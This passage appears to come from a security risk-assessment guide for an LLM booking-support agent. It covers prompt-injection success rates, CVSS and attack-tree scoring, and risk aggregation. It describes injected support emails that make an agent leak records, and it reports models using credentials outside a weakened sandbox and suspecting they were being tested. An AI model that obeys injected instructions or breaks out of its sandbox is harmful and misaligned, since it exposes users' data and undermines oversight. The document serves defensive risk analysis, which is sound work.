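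Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The results come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
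| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark. The choice of model matters, since an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

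Other tests give much higher rates. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists rates from May 2026 ranging from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable because the attacks and tasks differ.

An attack's success rate against a single model depends heavily on the attacker. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker using Gray Swan's Shade tool against the same model in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, 14 times the benchmark rate. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attacks adapted to a particular defence can get past it even when it looked strong in earlier tests.

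Public competitions are another source of evidence, since participants can write their own attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large competition on indirect prompt injection. People from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government bodies that test AI co-wrote the paper. It isn't fully independent, because some of them work for developers of the tested models, but a shared test prevents each company from choosing the one that suits it best.

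An injection's success rate also depends on the channel. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. An analyst should therefore look for separate rates for the support email and the web page instead of giving every injection vector the same figure.

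The most favourable result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that no attack succeeded against an Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic claims this near-immunity for its own software, but the booking developer reaches Claude through OpenClaw and can't assume that the same safeguards are present.

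### From a rate per attempt to a grade

An attacker who fails once can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares this formula with measured results. The November 2025 figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

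| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% in 10 |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% in 15 |
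| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% in 15 |

The formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but overestimates the attacker's chance of success over many, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A model may resist every attempt in one task and fail quickly in another, so once the easy cases have been broken, most further attempts fail. The developer doesn't know in advance whether the booking agent is an easy or a hard case. If a laboratory has measured repeated attempts, the analyst should use those figures. Otherwise the formula gives a cautious estimate, although an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than it predicts.

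To turn the result into a grade, the analyst has to attach numbers to the words. Suppose the developer decides that a yearly chance below 5% is Low, from 5% to 50% is Moderate, and anything higher is High. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, the formula gives these grades:

| Injection attempts in a year | Grade |
|---|---|
| Up to 25 | Low |
| 26 to 346 | Moderate |
| 347 or more | High |

One customer could send 26 emails in an afternoon. The count should also include attempts by everyone else who might try during the year, because the developer suffers the same leak whoever succeeds. Few people have reason to attack a small booking platform, so Moderate seems more reasonable than High if the agent runs on Opus 5 and the attacks resemble those in the benchmark. The adaptive attacker's rate against Opus 4.8 was 7.03% per attempt, and at that rate ten attempts would reach High.

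The developer could therefore also control the number of attempts by limiting how many emails from one sender the agent processes each day and sending the rest to a person. An attacker can open more email accounts, and a customer in a long exchange would sometimes have to wait, but the limit might keep the injection vector in a lower grade.

A control may lower the attack success rate without changing the grade. VentureBeat reports that, with safeguards on, the success rate against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface fell from 78.6% to 57.1% over 200 attempts, but both rates are High on the scale above. The analyst should record the measured rate next to the grade so that the record shows the improvement.

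The analyst also has to avoid counting a model's resistance to injection twice. A robust model could justify either a lower residual likelihood, because fewer injections work, or a higher skill requirement, because only a better attacker can write one that works. Resistance fits better in the residual likelihood, since the tests measure success directly. The skill rating can then reflect how hard the attack is to prepare, and it should fall when someone publishes an injection that a customer could copy.

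Rating every injection vector Low wouldn't necessarily lower the IS6 score, because the tree also contains agent phishing, and if that vector is High, the manipulation objective is High too. Closing the exits is a safer way to lower the score, because a Low second objective keeps the whole scenario at Low whatever the injection rate is.

### Evidence for the accident ratings

Injection rates are weak evidence of how often an agent makes a harmful mistake on its own. Some tests measure how often models overstep their limits when nobody is attacking. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for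 Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

These rates don't show how often the booking agent would overstep in ordinary work, because most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping the sandbox, which ordinary support work rarely requires. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

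The results are relevant to the read-only account in IS8, because an agent whose command has failed might use the old password in the workspace without an attacker telling it to. The developer should remove that password before rating the residual likelihood Low.

The developer could measure the error rate for the mistaken cancellation itself by giving the agent typical requests on a copy of the database and checking which rows change. The number of requests matters, as the number of attempts does for injection. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 commands that change data, and runs 20 such commands a week. By the same formula, the chance of at least one serious error in a year is about 65%.

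That is High on the scale above, while the paper rates hallucination Moderate. With a High likelihood and the owner's Moderate impact for accidents, IS8 would score 6 before any control. The paper also gets 6, but from a Moderate likelihood and a High impact. The developer would learn more from the two grades than from the score, because a frequent error with moderate consequences calls for routine checks and good backups, while a rarer and more damaging one may justify removing the agent's write access.

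## Scoring attack paths with CVSS exploitability

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, take their scores from published ratings of software flaws, whereas MATRA has the analyst judge how much skill each vector takes and how likely it is to succeed. Their example is an assistant for patients and clinicians. A web application receives a question, an orchestrator plans the work and calls outside tools such as translators and medical databases, and a language model writes the answer using electronic health records. They draw one attack tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering in medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to the records.

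These are attack–defence trees, which show controls as well as attacks. Each control is attached to the attack step it makes harder. For example, multi-factor authentication is attached to the step of hijacking a clinician's account.

### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns it. Public databases list known flaws by Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, usually with a CVSS rating.

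A CVSS base score has two parts. Exploitability measures how easy the flaw is to use, and impact measures the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Exploitability depends on four metrics, shown here with the weights from version 3.1:

| Metric | What it asks | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
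| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Must another person take part? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

The formulas are:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
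Base score     = Exploitability + Impact, at most 10,
                 rounded up to one decimal place
```

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a High loss, 0.22 for a Low loss and 0 for none, and a flaw with no impact on any of them scores 0 overall. An injected support email to the booking agent would have the highest possible exploitability, 3.89, if the attack works reliably, because the attacker sends it over the network and needs neither an account on the system nor any action from another person.

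These formulas apply when the damage stays within one "scope", meaning the resources that a single security authority controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume this throughout. The assumption may not hold for the booking agent. FIRST counts a database as part of an application's scope if only that application uses it, but the bookings database also serves the website and the payment program. CVSS has a separate formula for attacks that cross scopes, under which an easy attack with one High loss scores 8.6 instead of 7.5.

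FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) warns that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Nagaraja and Bahsi use the exploitability score as a stand-in for likelihood. This is reasonable for comparing two routes to the same harm, but an exploitability score of 3.89 does not indicate how often anyone will try the attack.

### Preconditions, execution and impact

Each path in the healthcare trees has three parts. The preconditions are what must go wrong before the attacker can use the exploit, the execution is the attack itself, and the impact is the attacker's goal at the root. For prompt injection, the attacker first needs control of the channel that carries prompts to the model. The tree lists five ways to get it: hijacking a user's account, hijacking a user's computer, being a malicious user, stealing an API key, or intercepting a web session. The execution is a direct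 or indirect injection.

The analyst scores the exploitability of each precondition and execution step by finding a CVE that resembles it and copying its four exploitability metrics. The analyst scores impact only at the root, to avoid counting the same harm twice. If the injection that exposes records and the email that sends them to the attacker each had an impact of 3.60, one leak would contribute 7.20 points. Keeping impact at the root also lets trees share branches, because hijacking a session is equally hard whether the attacker wants to change a diagnosis or read a patient's file, and only the harm differs.

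The scores combine as MATRA's grades do, with an OR node taking the highest score among its children and an AND node taking the lowest. A SAND node takes the lower of the scores for its preconditions and its execution.

Some preconditions give the attacker a stable foothold, while others depend on rare timing, which can also make the next step harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore replace the execution step's own attack complexity with the label that most of its preconditions have, counting a tie as High. They leave the other three metrics unchanged to avoid counting the same access requirement twice.

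### The worked example, corrected

The paper illustrates the calculation with a small path that has two alternative preconditions:

1. The first precondition has an exploitability of 2.8 and Low complexity. The second has 1.6 and High complexity.
2. The attacker needs only one of them, so the preconditions together score 2.8.
3. One label is Low and the other is High, so the rule for ties makes the execution step's complexity High.
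4. The paper assumes that the execution step then scores 2.1.
5. The path takes the lower of 2.8 and 2.1, which is 2.1.
6. The goal involves a High loss of confidentiality only, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60.
7. The base score is 2.1 + 3.60, or 5.7.

The printed example has three errors. It calls the majority "tie-free", although the labels are tied. It ends with an impact of 0.56 instead of the base score of 5.7. It also assumes an exploitability score of 2.1, which is impossible when attack complexity is High. The two highest possible scores are then 2.22 and 1.62, which would produce base scores of 5.9 and 5.3.

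### Thirteen of fifteen branches have the same score

Before any controls, the main branches of the three trees score as follows:

| Attacker's goal | Branches | Branches scoring 7.5 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfere in medical procedures | 5 | 4 | Intercepting a web session, 5.9 |
| Leak health records | 3 | 3 | None |
| Disrupt access to records | 7 | 6 | Flooding the model with prompts, 6.5 |

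Even the easiest attack can't score more than 7.5, because Nagaraja and Bahsi give each goal one High loss and no other losses. They acknowledge that the scores cluster, attribute this to these modelling choices, and advise against treating equal scores as equal risks. They had hoped that scoring whole paths would separate LLM attacks better than scoring each attack alone, but before controls are applied, it mostly doesn't.

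An earlier version of the method, in Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), separated risks more clearly. It rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them, which gave risk scores from 20 for misdiagnosing a critical illness down to 9 for mixing up two patients' information.

The structure of the CVSS trees is more informative than the scores. Prompt injection and weak authentication both appear under all three goals, and weak authentication enables session hijacking, manipulation of the orchestrator and overload. The paper calls such shared points choke points, where one control can interrupt several attacks. But fixing one may not change the scores. For example, all seven branches for disrupting access share a set of preconditions. Two of these, weak authentication and input interfaces without rate limits, score 3.89, so stronger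 authentication alone would leave the other open with the same score.

### Four ways to harden a path

A control lowers the score by changing one or more of the four metrics. Multi-factor authentication raises the privileges needed to hijack an account from Low to High, which cuts that step's score from 2.84 to 1.23. Guardrails that normalise text before it reaches the model raise the complexity of an injection. Requiring a person to approve an action changes user interaction from None to Required. Logging, alerts and key rotation do not change the score, because they limit the damage after an attack but do not make the attack harder.

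Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four strategies on two of the paths. Each cell gives the path's exploitability, its base score and the cost level of the controls.

| Strategy | Prompt injection | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 3.89, score 7.5 | 3.89, score 7.5 |
| Harden the main preconditions | 2.84, score 6.5, cost 3 | 2.84, score 6.5, cost 2–4 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62, score 5.3, cost 2–3 | 1.62, score 5.3, cost 3–4 |
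| Harden the execution only | 2.22, score 5.9, cost 1–3 | 1.62, score 5.3, cost 2–4 |
| Harden both | 1.62, score 5.3, cost 2–4 | 1.62, score 5.3, cost 3–4 |

For prompt injection, the first strategy protects users' computers by tying each session to a known device. Hijacked accounts and malicious users still score 2.84, so the path does too. Hardening every precondition lowers the path's score to 1.62. Adding human approval then makes no difference, because the path takes the lower score of its two parts. Human approval could be more useful combined with the guardrails, since together they lower the execution step to 1.62, and the path would score 5.3 without any change to accounts or devices.

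The cost levels run from 1, for a small configuration change by one engineer, to 4, for a programme across the whole organisation. They reflect engineering effort, infrastructure, operations and the burden on users. The table gives the range of levels among a strategy's controls, not their total, so hardening all preconditions (2–3) appears no more expensive than hardening one (3), although it takes six controls instead of one. Analysts comparing strategies should list the controls in each and estimate their combined cost.

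FIRST reserves the base score for a flaw as it exists everywhere the software runs, and puts local defences in a separate group of "environmental" metrics. The hardened figures reflect local defences, so they aren't official base scores. The arithmetic comes out the same here, but a hardened 5.3 isn't comparable with base scores in a public database.

More seriously, the prompt injection tree puts indirect injection after the five preconditions, as if the attacker always had to compromise an account, a device, a key or a session first. The paper's examples include poisoning an external knowledge base, which requires none of these. The booking agent has the same exposure, because a stranger can email instructions to the support mailbox. Login and device controls would leave that route at 3.89 and the path at 7.5. Indirect injection should therefore have its own branch, with preconditions such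 as being able to write to a source that the agent reads. For an agent like this one, hardening the execution step would help more than the table indicates.

### Testing the majority rule

Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the rule for ties as conservative. A conservative choice in a risk assessment errs towards overestimating risk, but rating complexity as High lowers the exploitability score.

The paper's own example of a control shows how this can mislead. Two preconditions both have Low complexity, and the execution step scores 2.84. A control then raises one precondition's complexity to High. The labels are now tied, so the execution step's complexity becomes High and its score falls to 1.62. But the attacker can use the other route and face the same execution step as before. If that route scores at least 2.84, the path should stay at 2.84. With one High loss, the base score would wrongly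 fall from 6.5 to 5.3. The booking developer would make the same mistake by filtering web pages and then lowering the score for instructions that arrive by email.

Adding a route to the tree can lower the score in the same way. A path with one easy precondition has a Low majority. Adding a difficult alternative creates a tie and makes the execution step look harder, even though an extra option can't make an attacker's job more difficult. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the preconditions, since splitting a difficult one in two counts it twice.

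The rule can also understate attack complexity. It replaces the execution step's own complexity, so an injection that rarely works gets a Low label whenever most of the ways to deliver it are simple. The rule preserves a High label that comes from a guardrail but not one that comes from the difficulty of the attack itself.

Scoring each route separately avoids these problems:

```
path exploitability = max over preconditions p of
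                      min(E(p), E(execution after p))
```

Here E means exploitability. The execution step has High complexity if the route, the attack itself or a guardrail makes it difficult. Applying each route's own label to the published hardening table gives the same ten scores, so the majority rule did not distort those results. It could easily distort the scores for a smaller tree, where one control can change the majority.

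The minimum in this formula also needs care because it can understate a chain's severity. FIRST gives an example of two flaws used in sequence. The first lets a remote attacker run code if a user takes part, and has an exploitability of 2.84. The second requires a local account and has an exploitability of 1.83. FIRST uses 2.84 for the whole chain because the first flaw provides the local access the second one needs. The minimum, 1.83, would lower the chain's base score from 8.8 to 7.8. An analyst should therefore rate the execution step assuming the attacker has already met the precondition. For example, an attacker who has stolen a clinician's account already has an ordinary user's privileges.

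### CVSS or MATRA for an LLM agent

Both methods need a map of the system and a tree. CVSS then needs a comparable flaw for each leaf, while MATRA needs an estimate of the attacker's capability, the skill required and the effect of existing controls. Public CVSS ratings are easier for others to check, provided the comparison is sound. For the hijacking of a user's computer, one of the flaws that Nagaraja and Bahsi use is a buffer overflow in Ivanti's remote-access gateways, which are not users' computers. That flaw also has two conflicting ratings. NIST's *CVE-2025-22457* (2025) gives it Low complexity, which makes its exploitability 3.89, but the vendor's own rating in MITRE's *CVE-2025-22457* (2025) is High, which makes it 2.22. The difference doesn't affect the healthcare scores, because Nagaraja and Bahsi list two other flaws for the same step and use the highest exploitability, but it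 would matter for a step with only one comparable flaw.

The example for indirect injection is closer to the booking agent and involves a crafted email and a Gmail toolkit from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. However, NIST's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025) marks the entry as disputed because the supplier blames user-written code. Many agent failures are ambiguous in this way because they come from the permissions and tools that a developer combined, and no single product contains the flaw.

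None of the four metrics describes the attacker, so a malicious customer and a more capable competitor would get the same score. Measured injection rates also have little effect on the score. An analyst could rate the complexity of injecting Claude Opus 5 as High, since FIRST reserves Low for attacks that succeed repeatedly, but CVSS has no further grades to distinguish between resistant models. MATRA's three grades are also coarse, but an analyst can tie them to a measured rate and a number of attempts.

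CVSS can't sensibly score an accident. When the booking agent cancels paid bookings by mistake, there is no attacker whose distance or privileges an analyst could rate. The healthcare tree includes bugs and logic flaws that send tasks to the wrong place, but their scores use metrics designed for attacks. Van hamme and colleagues give accidents a separate likelihood, which works much better for an agent that acts without approval.

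Many attacks on agents also have no CVE. In these cases, Nagaraja and Bahsi adapt the metrics of a similar flaw and record their reasons. They did this for prompt flooding, whose CVE had no official version 3.1 rating. An analyst would have to do the same for agent phishing. The resulting score, though given to two decimal places, depends on expert judgement, as it does in MATRA.

Other comparisons suggest that CVSS may underrate such attacks. Moia and colleagues rated LLM threats with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's risk rating method. The OWASP ratings were higher in most cases, with six threats rated critical compared with none under CVSS. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which evaluates security checks for agent skills, found average CVSS 4.0 scores of only 3.57 for skills with prompt injection and 1.84 for those that expose data. A language model judge still marked the data-exposing skills as suspicious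 because it could consider instructions to send data out. Neither comparison proves that the higher rating is correct, but a low CVSS score is a poor reason to ignore an agent skill.

Version 4.0, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), would help in places. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, it adds a metric for attack requirements and divides user interaction into passive and active. The passive/active split could help distinguish a Telegram image that loads when the developer opens a chat from a link the developer has to click. Nagaraja and Bahsi used version 3.1 because most of the flaws they needed had ratings in it, and they propose scoring the same trees with version 4.0 as future work.

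For the booking platform, CVSS is most useful for ordinary software flaws, such as a published bug in OpenClaw's gateway. The analyst can look up whether exploiting the bug requires an account or a user's click, and use that to set the skill and residual likelihood of the matching vector in MATRA. The support email and the mistaken cancellation still need ratings based on tests of the agent.

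## Adding up risk across scenarios without double-counting

Scenario scores help the booking developer decide which harms to work on first, but they don't measure the agent's total risk. The developer would want to know that total before deciding whether to keep the agent or go back to answering support mail by hand. NIST's glossary defines the missing step, *risk aggregation*, as combining several risks into one to understand the overall risk more completely.

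According to Van hamme and colleagues, keeping only the viable vectors in each tree "prevents double-counting in aggregate risk assessment". They don't add up the risk across the nine OpenClaw scenarios, so the case study doesn't test this claim.

An analyst can count a risk twice in three ways:

- A tree contains a misplaced vector, one that can't cause the harm at the root. An example is an email containing customer records in the tree for corrupted bookings (IS8).
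- Several trees contain the same real vector, such as the support email.
- Two scenarios describe the same harm, as IS2 (unauthorised messages) and IS9 (phishing messages) partly do.

The viability check removes misplaced vectors, but not shared vectors or overlapping harms. A shared vector, such as the support email, passes the check in every tree where it can do damage. Overlapping harms come from the wording of the scenarios, which the analyst settled before drawing any tree.

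### Misplaced vectors

In the IS8 accident tree, a read-only database account lowers the score from 6 to 3. Suppose the analyst copies a vector (an email reply containing records) from the leak tree into IS8's action objective and rates it High.

| | Correct tree | Tree with the misplaced vector |
|---|---|---|
| Action objective, no controls | High | High |
| Score, no controls | 6 | 6 |
| Action objective, read-only account | Low | High |
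| Score, read-only account | 3 | 6 |

The mistake doesn't change the score before controls, because the agent's write access already makes the action objective High. It shows up when the analyst tests the read-only account. The account blocks every real way to change a record, but the objective is still graded High because of the email reply. The developer could conclude that the account does nothing and leave the agent with write access.

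MATRA's scores take a maximum rather than a sum, so strictly speaking the misplaced vector isn't double-counted. It would inflate a total that counts vectors, but for MATRA's scores the stronger reason to remove it is that it can hide the benefit of a control.

### Shared vectors in weakest-link scores

Sharing a vector across trees does not distort MATRA's scenario scores, even though the support email appears in most of the trees for attackers. A theorem in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) explains why.

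MATRA works up a tree from its leaves, which is called bottom-up evaluation. One operation combines the values at OR nodes and another combines them at AND nodes. Each step uses only the values directly below it, so the calculation doesn't account for two branches containing the same leaf. Suppose an attack requires "a or b" and also "b or c", where a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. Doing b once satisfies both requirements, so the cheapest attack costs 2. The bottom-up calculation picks b in each pair and adds its cost twice, which gives 4.

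Double-counting can change which attack looks cheapest. Kordy and Wideł (2018), in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, describe a thief who wants money from a bank account. In the online attack, one phishing campaign costing 70 yields both the user name and the password. Stealing the victim's phone costs 60 and making the transfer costs 10, for a total of 140. The bottom-up calculation counts phishing twice and gives 210, so the cheapest attack appears to be one that costs 165 and uses a hidden camera at a cash machine and a stolen card. A bank relying on that result might protect its keypads before addressing the cheaper online attack.

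Using a value twice does no harm if the operation is idempotent, meaning that combining a value with itself gives the same value. The maximum and minimum have this property, since the higher of two Moderates is Moderate and so is the lower. Addition and multiplication do not. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up result is exact for trees with shared nodes if both operations are idempotent and also "absorbing". For MATRA's operations, absorption means:

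```
max(x, min(x, y)) = x
```

If a support email is enough for an attack, a second attack that needs the email and a web page can't have a higher grade. Leaving this redundant attack in the calculation therefore doesn't change the result.

The maximum and minimum meet both conditions. Even if the support email appears in six trees, or twice in one, every scenario still gets the grade of its easiest complete attack. Taking the highest score across all nine scenarios avoids double-counting for the same reason. The theorem covers trees with OR and AND nodes, but for these grades the analyst can treat a SAND node as an AND node, because the order of the steps doesn't affect which grade is lowest.

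"Exact" here means only that the calculation correctly finds the grade of the easiest attack, which is different from the chance that some attack succeeds.

### One injection that leads to three harms

Shared vectors matter once the analyst replaces grades with probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that an injected support email redirects the agent during the year. The injected instructions tell the agent to leak customer records, cancel bookings and send false messages to customers. If the agent follows them, each action succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the other two. Each of the three scenarios then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

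There are three ways an analyst might calculate the chance of at least one harm:

```
Shared injection:       0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) = 0.392
Independent scenarios:  1 − 0.8³         = 0.488
Simple sum:             0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2  = 0.6
```

Only 0.392 is correct. The injection fails half the time, and when it does, none of the three harms occurs. Treating the scenarios as independent assumes that the attacker gets a separate injection for each one. The sum is even less accurate because it also counts a year with two harms twice. With six such scenarios, it would reach 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

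The full distribution shows another difference:

| Harms in the year | Shared injection | Independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.512 |
| One | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Two | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Three | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Average number | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a shared injection, the developer is more likely to get through the year unharmed, but also four times as likely to suffer all three harms. A developer who works alone might survive a leak or a wave of false cancellations, but not both in the same month. NIST similarly warns in its risk assessment guide that risks which materialise together can exceed what an organisation can bear.

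Adding up the scenarios' probabilities can overstate the risk even when those probabilities are small. Fault tree analysts often use a "rare event approximation", which adds up the probabilities of unlikely failures because two of them seldom happen together. But harms with a common cause often happen together, even when the cause is rare. If the injection's chance were only 0.005, each scenario would have a probability of 0.002 and the sum would be 0.006, still about 53% higher than the correct figure of 0.00392.

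The support email should stay in all three trees, with a label showing that it is the same event. Keeping it in only one tree to avoid double-counting would leave a real attack out of the trees for cancelled bookings and false messages, and the developer could overlook the controls those scenarios need.

To measure what each control achieves, the analyst should recalculate the chance of at least one harm with and without it, instead of adding up the reductions for each scenario. Blocking the leak completely would remove a scenario with a probability of 0.2, but the chance of at least one harm would fall only from 0.392 to 0.32, because the same injection can still cause the other two harms. Cutting the injection's chance from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the chance of at least one harm to about 0.078.

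### Calculating with several shared steps

With one shared step, the analyst can split the calculation into two cases, as above. More shared steps mean more cases, and a binary decision diagram is a compact way to organise them. The diagram asks about one step at a time and merges cases that leave the same questions open. For the three harms, it first asks whether the injection works, then whether each action does, and stops as soon as one harm has happened. The analyst calculates from the last question back to the first:

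```
False messages:       0.4
Cancelled bookings:   0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4   = 0.64
Leaked records:       0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64  = 0.784
Injection:            0.5 × 0.784       = 0.392
```

Safety engineers already calculate probabilities for fault trees this way, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues extend the technique to many other measures of an attack tree. The computation time is proportional to the size of the diagram. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers prove that the general problem is NP-hard but note that the diagrams are usually compact in practice. A booking agent with a few dozen vectors is unlikely to cause difficulty.

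Repeating a step can also make a risk look too small. Suppose the analyst lists a malicious email plugin under both objectives of IS6, because it could add instructions to incoming mail and forward the records to its maker. If the chance that the plugin is malicious is 0.02, and a malicious plugin always does both, the probability of a leak by this route is 0.02. Multiplying the two entries gives 0.0004, which is 50 times too low. Taking the lower of two grades instead would have given the right result, because both entries would have the same grade. In general, treating a repeated step as independent makes the total too high at an OR node and too low at an AND node.

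### Deciding whether two entries are the same event

The analyst has to decide what a repeated entry means before choosing a formula. Kordy and Wideł distinguish nodes that stand for a single action, such as cutting off a building's power, from nodes that share a name but stand for separate actions, such as a burglar going through the same door once to enter and again to leave.

Bossuat and Kordy (2017), in *Evil Twins*, consider a student who picks one lock to enter a building and another to enter the teacher's office. An analyst can treat the two entries as one when working out what skills the student needs, because the same skill works on both doors, but must include both when listing the actions in the attack. Bossuat and Kordy criticise methods that treat every repetition as independent and methods that ignore repetitions, because a real tree can contain both independent repetitions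 and repeated references to the same action. They propose using labels to distinguish them.

In the booking trees, one support email with three harmful instructions is a single event, so its entries should have the same identifier, such as V2. Three emails sent on different days are three events, V2a, V2b and V2c, but they are probably not independent, because the same model and plugin process all of them and wording that has worked once has a good chance of working again. Success can also carry over between models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) found that attacks on models acting as judges of other models' answers often transferred between open models.

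Exits can depend on each other too. In IS6, the sandbox's network setting blocks both the curl upload and the DNS lookup, so if that setting is wrong, both are open.

NIST advises organisations to look for relationships between risks when they aggregate them. One risk can make another more likely, as when a leaked password leads to a stolen database. It can also make another less likely. For example, an agent that has brought a database down can't copy records from it until someone restarts it.

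When the analyst can't tell how strongly the scenarios are connected, the chance of at least one harm must still lie between the largest single probability and the sum of them all, which for the three scenarios means between 0.2 and 0.6. Even a range that wide may be enough for a decision. For instance, if the developer would reject any deployment with a yearly chance of harm above 0.1, they would reject this one wherever the true value falls in the range.

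### Adding expected losses

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. Unlike the chance of at least one harm, it can be added across scenarios even when they share an injection. If each of the three harms costs $10,000, the expected loss is 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000 a year in both columns of the earlier table. Sharing an injection makes the losses more likely to occur together but doesn't change their average.

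This works only if the harms are distinct and their costs add up. IS2 and IS9 are not distinct. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of an incident in which the agent sends unauthorised messages, and half of these incidents involve phishing. A phishing incident costs $30,000 and any other costs $10,000:

| Calculation | IS2 | IS9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS2 covers all unauthorised messages | $4,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
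| IS2 excludes phishing | $1,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |

The correct total is $4,000. The first row is $3,000 too high because the IS2 figure already includes the phishing incidents. The analyst has to rewrite IS2 to cover unauthorised messages other than phishing, because changing the vectors would not remove the overlap. Scoring impact once at the root, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, prevents double-counting within a tree, but not between two trees whose roots describe the same harm.

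A database password leaked in IS3 can give an attacker the customer records in IS6, so an analyst could easily count the cost of the stolen records in both scenarios.

*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) presents a model that avoids double-counting. Any node in the tree can have its own damage value, and an attack's total damage is the sum over all the nodes it reaches. In the paper's example, an attacker can stop production at a factory with a cyberattack, or by breaking in and destroying a robot with a bomb. Stopping production costs $200,000, losing the robot costs another $100,000, and the forced entry costs $10,000. The cyberattack therefore does $200,000 of damage and the bombing $310,000. An attacker who does both still causes $310,000, because the production stoppage is counted only once.

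For the booking platform, the analyst gives each harm only its direct cost. Suppose replacing stolen keys and passwords costs $5,000 and a leak of customer records costs $50,000. The injection again has a probability of 0.5. Once it works, there are two routes to the records:

- The agent sends them in an email, with probability 0.4.
- The agent sends the attacker the workspace's secrets, with probability 0.2, and the attacker uses the password to copy the database, with probability 0.5. The whole route has a probability of 0.1.

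If the two routes are independent once the injection has worked, the calculation is:

```
P(secrets leak) = 0.5 × 0.2               = 0.10
P(records leak) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9)   = 0.23
Expected loss   = 0.10 × $5,000 + 0.23 × $50,000
                = $500 + $11,500          = $12,000
```

An analyst who also counted the customer records that the password exposes under IS3 would count that loss twice, adding 0.05 × $50,000, or $2,500, and getting $14,500. Leaving the password route out of IS6 without counting its loss under IS3 would understate the risk.

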